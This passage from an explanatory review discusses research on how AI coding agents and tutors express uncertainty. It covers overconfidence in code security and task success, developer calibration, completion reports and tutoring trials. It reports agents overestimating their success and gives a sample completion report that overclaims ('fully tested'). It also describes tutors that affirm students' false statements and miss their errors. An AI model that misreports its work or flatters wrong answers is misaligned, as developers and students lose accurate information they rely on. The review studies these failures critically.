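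| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.25 | 0.15 | 46% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.41 | 0.29 | 86% |

Part of this improvement comes from how the researchers worded the question. They told the models to assume that the code worked, but counted broken code as insecure. Once they removed the broken code, the scoring matched the question, so the figures for working code are the fairer measure of the models' security estimates. Running the functional tests first is good practice anyway, because a security estimate isn't useful for a program that doesn't run.

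The paper reports that about a third of GPT-4o-mini's code was insecure when the model's confidence was at least 80%. That figure is actually the share of all its code that was both insecure and rated this highly, and it is only 17% in another table. Since only about 14% of all its code was secure, more than half of the highly rated code was insecure even by the lower figure. The models were even worse at judging repairs to whole projects, with calibration errors of 0.70 to 0.73, partly because patches that didn't build also counted as insecure.

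Low confidence can warn of a fault that the model is unable to fix. When the researchers sent low-confidence code back for up to three rounds of repair, at most 2.4% of it became secure. The repairs also broke 7% of the working programs from Gemini and about 70% of those from the other two models. For now, when confidence is low, involving a person is better than letting the model try again.

### What agents expect of their own work

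A coding agent can go wrong at any step, so its chance of success depends on more than its confidence in one answer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems that typically require changes to several files. One copy of a model did the work, and another estimated the chance of success. This assessor could read the project but could not run the tests that would decide the outcome.

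Before the work began, the researchers asked the assessor for estimates based only on the task and the existing code. During the work, they gave it the steps so far, and afterwards they gave it the finished patch to review. In another version of the review, they prompted it to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving a number.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
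| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After finishing | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Three-quarters of the way through its tasks, Opus 4.5 underestimated its chances of success by 10 points, although the paper's abstract describes every result as overconfident. Confidence fell during most tasks whether or not they were going well, and Opus 4.5's fell slightly more on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points).

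Which way of asking worked best depends on what the developer wants from the number.

| | Calibration error: GPT | Calibration error: Gemini | Calibration error: Opus | AUROC: GPT | AUROC: Gemini | AUROC: Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three-quarters through | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| After finishing | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
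| After looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Kaddour and colleagues recommend the search for bugs as the best calibrated method, but this holds only among estimates made before or after the work. For GPT and Opus, estimates made three-quarters of the way through had a lower error, but only because the models had become less confident overall, which brought their estimates closer to the low success rate. These mid-task estimates separated good work from bad little better than chance.

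Estimates made before the work distinguished success from failure slightly better than an ordinary review of the finished patch in all three models, but with only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the assessor first estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact setting it needed. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

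The search for bugs lowered GPT's confidence in good and bad patches by almost the same amount, so simple rescaling could have the same effect more cheaply. It lowered Gemini's and Opus's confidence more for bad patches than for good ones, though the difference was again not statistically reliable. The search cost 52 cents a task, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review.

Each model would have scored better by always stating its actual success rate than it did with any of its estimates before or after the work. Doing so would have given Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Opus. The best scores the researchers obtained were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, respectively. Agreement between models also offered little protection against error. Before starting, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those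 shared predictions were right. All three models now have successors, which may judge their work better.

When reviewers are told to look for bugs, their reasons may be more useful than their percentages. One patch was supposed to make a book identifier appear in the search results of Open Library, an online catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out and gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch did fail. A developer can quickly check a specific objection like that, but can't tell from "25%" alone what might be wrong.

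### How developers judge generated code

Developers can be overconfident about the same code. Onagh and Nayebi divided 72 participants into three groups. One group went straight to ChatGPT, another first filled in a basic template with the goal, inputs, outputs and constraints, and the third wrote a detailed specification. The specification included rules that must always hold, things the program must not do, edge cases and how to break ties. Everyone then predicted how their program would do on hidden tests.

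| Specification | Hidden tests passed | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None required | 34.7% | 57.5% | +22.8 points |
| Basic template | 40.4% | 46.1% | +5.7 points |
| Detailed | 65.5% | 43.3% | −22.2 points |

People who wrote no specification overestimated their results by about 23 percentage points, and did so again after revising their programs for a new requirement. Those who wrote a detailed specification produced much better code but trusted it less. Onagh and Nayebi describe this as improved calibration, but this group underestimated their results by about as much as the first group overestimated theirs. Underestimating is usually safer, because it leads to unnecessary checking instead of undetected faults.

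Writing down the edge cases probably gave people specific things to worry about. A developer who hasn't considered day 30 has no reason to doubt `days > 30`, however carefully they read it. Writing the document also made people spend time planning, so the experiment can't show how much the document itself contributed. Participants saw no statement of confidence from the model, and the programs were small, so the results are better evidence about vague requests than about hedging by models.

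### A hedge, a mark, a test or a question

An assistant that is unsure about day 30 could tell the developer in several ways. The simplest is to add a sentence to its summary, such as "This should work, but check the date logic." People who never open the code can still see this warning, but they have to find the problem themselves. If the assistant adds a similar sentence to every summary, they will stop looking.

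A mark on the line would take the developer straight to the `>` symbol. But a tool that placed marks by token probability would also highlight harmless choices, such as whether to call a variable `fee` or `charge`. Lin and colleagues note that some methods for locating uncertain code need another model trained on records of code edits, which are seldom available. Marks also can't flag code that the agent never wrote. In the Open Library patch, the new line was fine, and the fault was in a function that the agent hadn't changed.

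A failing test is much stronger evidence than either, because it gives an exact input and a wrong result that anyone can reproduce. If the function crashed on an invoice with no date, a test would show this and the assistant would not need to hedge. But a test for day 30 needs an expected answer that only the developer can supply. If the assistant guesses that answer, its test will pass and show only that the code matches the guess.

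The remaining option is to ask the developer, "Should the fee start on day 30 or day 31?" Answering takes a few seconds and removes the doubt. Rathnasuriya and Yang propose much the same approach, in which a system asks when the request is incomplete, looks up outside information it lacks, and runs tests when the risk is in the code. Questions interrupt people, so an assistant should ask only about choices that change the result. An agent working overnight may have to pick the more likely interpretation and report that it did.

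Simply giving a model permission to decline may achieve little. Rathnasuriya and Yang told their four small models to write code only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to answer "I don't know". In their example, the task was to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, but OpenCoder confidently wrote a check for the sum of two squares. They report the same tendency in the other models but don't give a rate.

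### What a completion report should contain

Suppose an agent has added the late fee to a billing system. It wrote four tests, which passed, but it couldn't run the existing billing tests because they need a database it had no access to. Its report might read:

> Late fees now work for all overdue invoices. The feature is fully tested and ready to go live.

"All" and "fully tested" both claim more than the agent knows. A more accurate report would be:

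> Invoices now get the late fee from day 31. I wrote tests for invoices of 10, 30, 31 and 45 days, and all four pass. I could not run the existing billing tests because they need a database I can't reach, and I have not tested invoices in foreign currencies. I assumed that "after 30 days" means no fee on day 30, and that the fee applies once, not every month. Could you confirm both before this goes live?

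The longer report contains no "probably" or "I think", yet it gives a much better idea of what could go wrong. The developer can confirm or correct both assumptions in a short reply and run the billing tests on a machine that has the database. Software can also check much of the report against the agent's log of commands and results. It could fill in the list of tests automatically, so that this part wouldn't depend on the model's account of its own work.

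The agent can't list a risk it hasn't detected, such as mishandling invoices that a customer has already partly paid. A separate review for faults might catch this problem, and the report should then describe it instead of giving a lower confidence percentage. If the developer also wants an overall figure, the agent's success rate on similar tasks is probably a better guide than its own estimate.

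## Tutoring and study

Students are less able than programmers to catch a model's mistakes, because a student who could spot an error in an explanation probably wouldn't need the explanation. They may also remember the error and build later work on it. Students are still learning to judge what they know, partly from how teachers respond to their answers, so a tutor that praises a wrong answer misleads them about both the subject and how well they understand it.

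A tutor can be unsure of the subject matter or of what the student has misunderstood. Suppose a student solving 2(x + 3) = 10 writes 2x + 3 = 10 and gets x = 3.5. The tutor has to know that the answer is x = 2, and also why the student missed it. The student may not know that the 2 multiplies everything in the bracket, or may know this and have been careless. Either cause produces the same written line, so a tutor can be certain about the algebra and still have good reason to doubt its diagnosis.

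### Approving wrong answers

*EduWild* (2026), which classifies the failures of classroom chatbots, distinguishes missed errors from false errors. In its example of a missed error, a student writes 7 × 8 = 54 and the chatbot replies "Exactly right, well done." A false error occurs when a chatbot marks correct work as wrong, such as a valid proof that differs from the reference solution. Missed errors are probably more harmful, since a student whose correct proof is rejected at least has a reason to object. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites 2023 research in which feedback that called a wrong answer correct had negative effects on students, who found such mistakes harder to detect.

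*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes a programming lesson in which an AI tutor missed a student's error. The student wrote that a piece of code copied a list and discarded everything that wasn't a string, when it actually discarded the strings. The tutor accepted the answer, and the student noticed the mistake only when the tutor showed some model answers. Participants reported other mistakes by the tutor, such as marking a correct answer wrong, five times with the human tutor and five times with the AI.

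Training can make a tutoring model more likely to leave a student's errors uncorrected. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) examined tutoring models whose training rewarded encouragement, one form of the rewards for agreeable answers described earlier. They looked for "agreeable inaccuracies", where a tutor affirms a student's false statement or fails to correct it. When a student claimed that Pythagoras's theorem gives the perimeter of any triangle, one of their tutors replied, "That's a great insight!" Another model simulated the students, and GPT-4.1 searched the conversations for errors.

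| Tutoring model | Agreeable inaccuracies | Words | Per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tio and colleagues' own | 40 | 148,063 | 0.27 |
| TutorRL Thinking | 27 | 77,755 | 0.35 |
| TutorRL | 9 | 22,880 | 0.39 |
| SocraticLM | 83 | 134,749 | 0.62 |

Two ordinary models had higher rates, but each made only one such error in fewer than 1,000 words, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of training. The rate also depends on how much a tutor writes, since the same number of errors gives a lower rate in a longer text. The share of students' false statements that each tutor left uncorrected would be a more useful measure. Some of the counted errors may also have been deliberate, because a good tutor sometimes holds back a correction so that the student can find the mistake.

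Students can also influence a model's judgement by suggesting an answer. In *Check My Work?* (2025), GPT-4.1 nano was up to 15% more accurate when the student mentioned the right answer, and a wrong suggestion had the opposite effect. More capable models tended to be less affected. A student who writes "I got 3.5, is that right?" may therefore get a less reliable reply than one who just asks for help with the equation.

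### Confident diagnoses

Questions in language lessons often have no single correct answer, so a tutor has more reason to express doubt. *Ceci n'est pas une explication* (Knight, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes feedback that looks helpful but has a hidden flaw. A learner who uses the wrong past form of a verb may not know the form, have misunderstood the context, or have overlooked which subject the verb goes with. Each cause calls for different teaching. If the tutor confidently picks the wrong one, the learner may practise verb forms for a week and keep making the mistake.

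Other failures are harder to classify as errors. If a job application is grammatically perfect but much too informal, feedback that checks only the grammar would miss the problem. A tutor may also correct every small slip, so that the learner can't tell which ones matter. Knight and colleagues observed such patterns in a preliminary evaluation of leading models but don't report how often they occurred. They also don't resolve how a tutor should express doubt when several wordings are acceptable, or how an evaluator could distinguish proper doubt from evasiveness.

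Models can be just as confident when judging social attitudes. Arronte Alvarez and Fincham (2026), in *Identifying High-Confidence Social Biases in LLMs for Trustworthy Conversational Tutoring Agents*, had a model rewrite real English lessons so that each included one stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or neutral remark. Two experts checked the results, leaving 1,727 conversations. Three other models then classified the remark in each conversation and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

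| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 89 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 93 | 91 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 97 | 94 |

The models did better than the 35% accuracy of always choosing the most common label, but their confidence hardly distinguished right judgements from wrong ones. When asked to reconsider, they changed their answers in only 0.1% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a confidence of at least 90 for 34% of its errors and below 70 for only 4%.

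This test measures whether models notice bias, not how often they produce it. Sonnet recognised 56% of the stereotypes but only 18% of the anti-stereotypical remarks, though calling one of those remarks neutral is less harmful than missing a stereotype. The risk for students comes from the tutor's feedback. Arronte Alvarez and Fincham report that a model's confidence strongly influenced the feedback it would give, so a tutor that confidently misses a slur may praise the student's grammar without addressing the slur.

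### More favourable results

Models rate their certainty more accurately on exam questions. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) gave 20 models 4,515 multiple-choice questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, using three styles of prompt. The models rated their certainty in each answer on an eleven-point scale. When they reported the most certainty, more than 90% of their answers were right, compared with an average of 81% over all answers. Accuracy fell steadily as reported certainty fell.

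A student could use ratings like these to decide which answers to look up, but the ratings may reflect the subject more than the individual question, since the models got 94% of human sciences questions right and only 63% of mathematics questions. The exams test only part of what a tutor does, and because they are public, some models may have seen the questions in training, as Godoy acknowledges.

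A trial in five British secondary schools, which Google and the learning platform Eedi report in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), provides stronger evidence about teaching. Over seven weeks, 165 students aged 13 to 15 worked through short sets of multiple-choice mathematics questions. The researchers assigned 91 of them to receive a prewritten hint whenever they got the first question in a set wrong, and the other 74 to chat with a tutor instead. The software randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the student saw it.

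| Outcome | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Eventually answered a question in the set correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next set right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat helped students correct mistakes much more than hints did. The last row shows the best test of learning, because students answered that question on a new topic without help. Supervised LearnLM had a 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on that question, but the 95% interval ran from −1.4 to +12.4, so the true difference could be zero. The trial also couldn't measure effects over months, because the same students switched between human tutors and LearnLM.

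The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The researchers reviewed the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten and found five factual errors, which they report as 0.1% of all drafts. An error that a tutor missed and sent to the student would not be counted, so 0.1% is best read as a minimum.

The learning results also reflect a qualified teacher working with a model, so a school that used the model alone would get different results. Most of the teachers' changes were unrelated to factual accuracy. About 44% of the changes adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. An unsupervised tutor might be just as accurate but lose the student's attention.

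LearnLM also had an easier task than most tutors. Its instructions included the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind that answer. In the equation example, they would have stated that the student had forgotten to multiply the 3. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well the model could diagnose a mistake by itself.

### Working out what a student knows

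Current tutors seem to be weakest at diagnosing what a student still needs to learn. Tio and colleagues tested this with simulated students who had to master up to 20 subtopics, some of which depended on others, within 100 exchanges. The tutor had to judge from the student's replies how much more teaching each subtopic needed. GPT-5 mini brought the student to full mastery in 3% of sessions and Gemini 3 Flash in 23%, while choosing subtopics at random did so in 28%. When the researchers told the two models how much practice each subtopic required, both succeeded every time.

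The models could therefore plan the lessons when there was no uncertainty about the student. There were only 30 sessions for each, so Gemini's shortfall against random choice could be due to chance. Both models are also small, and stronger models in the same families now exist. Tio and colleagues got better results by giving the two jobs to different programs. One tallied the student's good and bad replies and chose the next subtopic, while a small language model conducted the conversation. Together they succeeded in about 80% of sessions. Real students may be harder to assess than simulated ones because they guess, copy and forget.

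A tutor that can't settle on one interpretation can still choose a reply that works reasonably well under several. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, do this with a standard rule from decision theory. The software generates several candidate replies y and picks the one with the highest expected utility:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{\omega} u(y, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid x)$$

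Here x is the conversation so far, ω is a teaching strategy, p(ω | x) is the probability that this strategy suits the situation, and u(y, ω) is a score for how well the reply y teaches and how well it fits the strategy.

Suppose the probabilities for the student who wrote 2x + 3 = 10 are 0.5 for asking the student to explain the step, 0.3 for pointing to the bracket and 0.2 for giving the correct line. The utilities below are invented.

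| Reply | Explain (0.5) | Direct (0.3) | Tell (0.2) | Expected utility | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How did you get your second line?" | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.1 |
| "What does the 2 outside the bracket multiply?" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.3 |
| "The second line should be 2x + 6 = 10." | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| "Have another look at your work." | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

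A tutor that committed to the most likely strategy would ask how the student got the second line. The rule instead picks the question about the bracket, which suits two strategies fairly well. Daheim and Gurevych also tried a cautious rule that scores each reply only by its lowest utility. In this example it would choose "Have another look at your work", which is never very bad or very helpful. They found that in practice, too, cautious rules could favour generic replies like this one.

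To limit this, the software can first drop implausible strategies using conformal prediction, which sets a cut-off from past examples so that the remaining strategies include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. If that removed "tell" from the table, the cautious rule too would choose the question about the bracket. The guarantee is weaker for tutoring than for many tasks because it assumes that one strategy is right, and good teachers often disagree.

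The method models uncertainty about which teaching strategy to use, so it addresses the student's misunderstanding only indirectly. A developer could replace the strategies with possible misunderstandings and keep the same formula, but the formula rates each reply by its immediate value. Asking "How did you get your second line?" has a further benefit, because the answer would show whether the student misunderstands brackets or was careless. The formula would count this benefit only if the developer included it in the utility. Daheim and Gurevych tested the method on recorded mathematics dialogues and found that it could raise the utility of replies, but this does not yet show that students learn more.

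### Whether doubt changes what students learn

Few experiments have tested how a tutor's hedges affect learning. More evidence exists about what happens when a tutor is wrong and gives no warning. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, most participants struggled to find a chatbot's factual errors even though they had reading materials and the internet. Undetected errors harmed their learning and their belief in their own ability. According to the Stevens Institute of Technology, where one of the researchers works, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, despite a small payment for doing so. They got 25% to 30% of practice problems right when the chatbot made errors and 60% to 66% when it didn't.

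*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, is the most direct test of hedging. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Because the chatbot hedged every answer, learners couldn't use its hedging to tell which ones to doubt. Li and colleagues conclude that expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that designers have to keep learners working when they turn away from the chatbot. Shorter replies helped learners notice logical errors but didn't lead them to consult other sources more often.

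A general warning that a tutoring system can make mistakes can change students' behaviour even when its guidance is correct. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, studied 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who practised equations with a cartoon fox whose hints were all prewritten and correct. Some students read that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others read only that they should pay careful attention.

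Students who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. Suspicion of the fox would more likely have led them to ask it for fewer hints, although they may have wanted to compare one hint with another. The warning may instead have made them less sure of themselves. Their error rate and speed didn't change reliably, and cancelled classes kept many students from taking the final test, so the effect on learning is unknown.

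Wrong feedback doesn't always prevent learning. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 people twelve mathematics problems. One group got feedback that was always right, another got feedback that was wrong half the time, a third got feedback that was always wrong, and a fourth got none. The groups whose feedback was always right or always wrong both learned more than the group without feedback. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no reliable gain.

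Steinbach and colleagues suggest that people noticed the constant errors, spent longer on the feedback and thought harder. They also became more confused. Users of an ordinary chatbot are less likely to be this careful, because it is right often enough that they stop looking for mistakes. People who already knew more mathematics were better at recognising inaccurate feedback, so beginners were the least protected against it.

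In another trial, an AI helped students learn even though they were warned that it made mistakes. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) describes an AI "Peer" for physics students, who were told at the outset that it could get up to 40% of questions wrong. Among 165 students, those who discussed their misconceptions with it scored an average of 10.5 percentage points higher on the final test. The gain came from the whole discussion, so it doesn't show how much the warning contributed.

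None of these experiments used a tutor that hedged only when it was likely to be wrong, which is the kind researchers are trying to build. They also do not show whether hedges help students judge what they know. This matters because adults in the film quiz described earlier almost stopped saying "I don't know" once they had a chatbot to ask. Researchers could test whether hedges help by asking students to predict their marks before taking an exam without the chatbot.

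### Good habits or confusion

Wineburg and Ziv (2025), in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, argue that "I don't know" is essential to learning, and compare chatbots to students who skip the reading and raise their hands anyway. On this view, a tutor that admits doubt sets a good example. Current tutors otherwise teach students little about judging their own understanding. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined feedback on statistics exams and found that advice on how students could monitor their own learning was by far the least common kind.

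The lack of knowledge that makes a tutor's errors dangerous to beginners can also make its warnings harmful. A beginner who reads "this may be wrong" about a correct rule for brackets can't check it and may abandon the rule. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) considers the argument that students can learn critical thinking by catching a tutor's mistakes, but concludes that most false feedback is undesirable. It still recommends that the system indicate when it can't determine whether a solution is correct.

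The experiments give more support to the second view when the doubt is general. Most beginners can't find the error after a blanket warning. But doubt is much easier to use when it comes with a check the student can do. If the tutor says, "I'm not certain of this answer, so put x = 3.5 back into the first equation," the check takes a few seconds. The left side comes to 13 instead of 10, and the student has learned a way to test any solution. Answers in history and literature can rarely be tested so quickly, so there the tutor would have to send the student to a textbook or a teacher.

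A tutor also has to make clear whether it is unsure of its own knowledge or the student's. Teachers often ask "Are you sure?" when they know the student is wrong, and LearnLM kept prompting students to explain answers that were already right. A student who often hears such questions can't take them as a sign that the tutor is unsure. A tutor could instead say, "The second line is wrong, but I can't tell whether you forgot the rule or copied it too quickly." This shows that the tutor is sure of the error but not its cause, and invites the student to say which it was.
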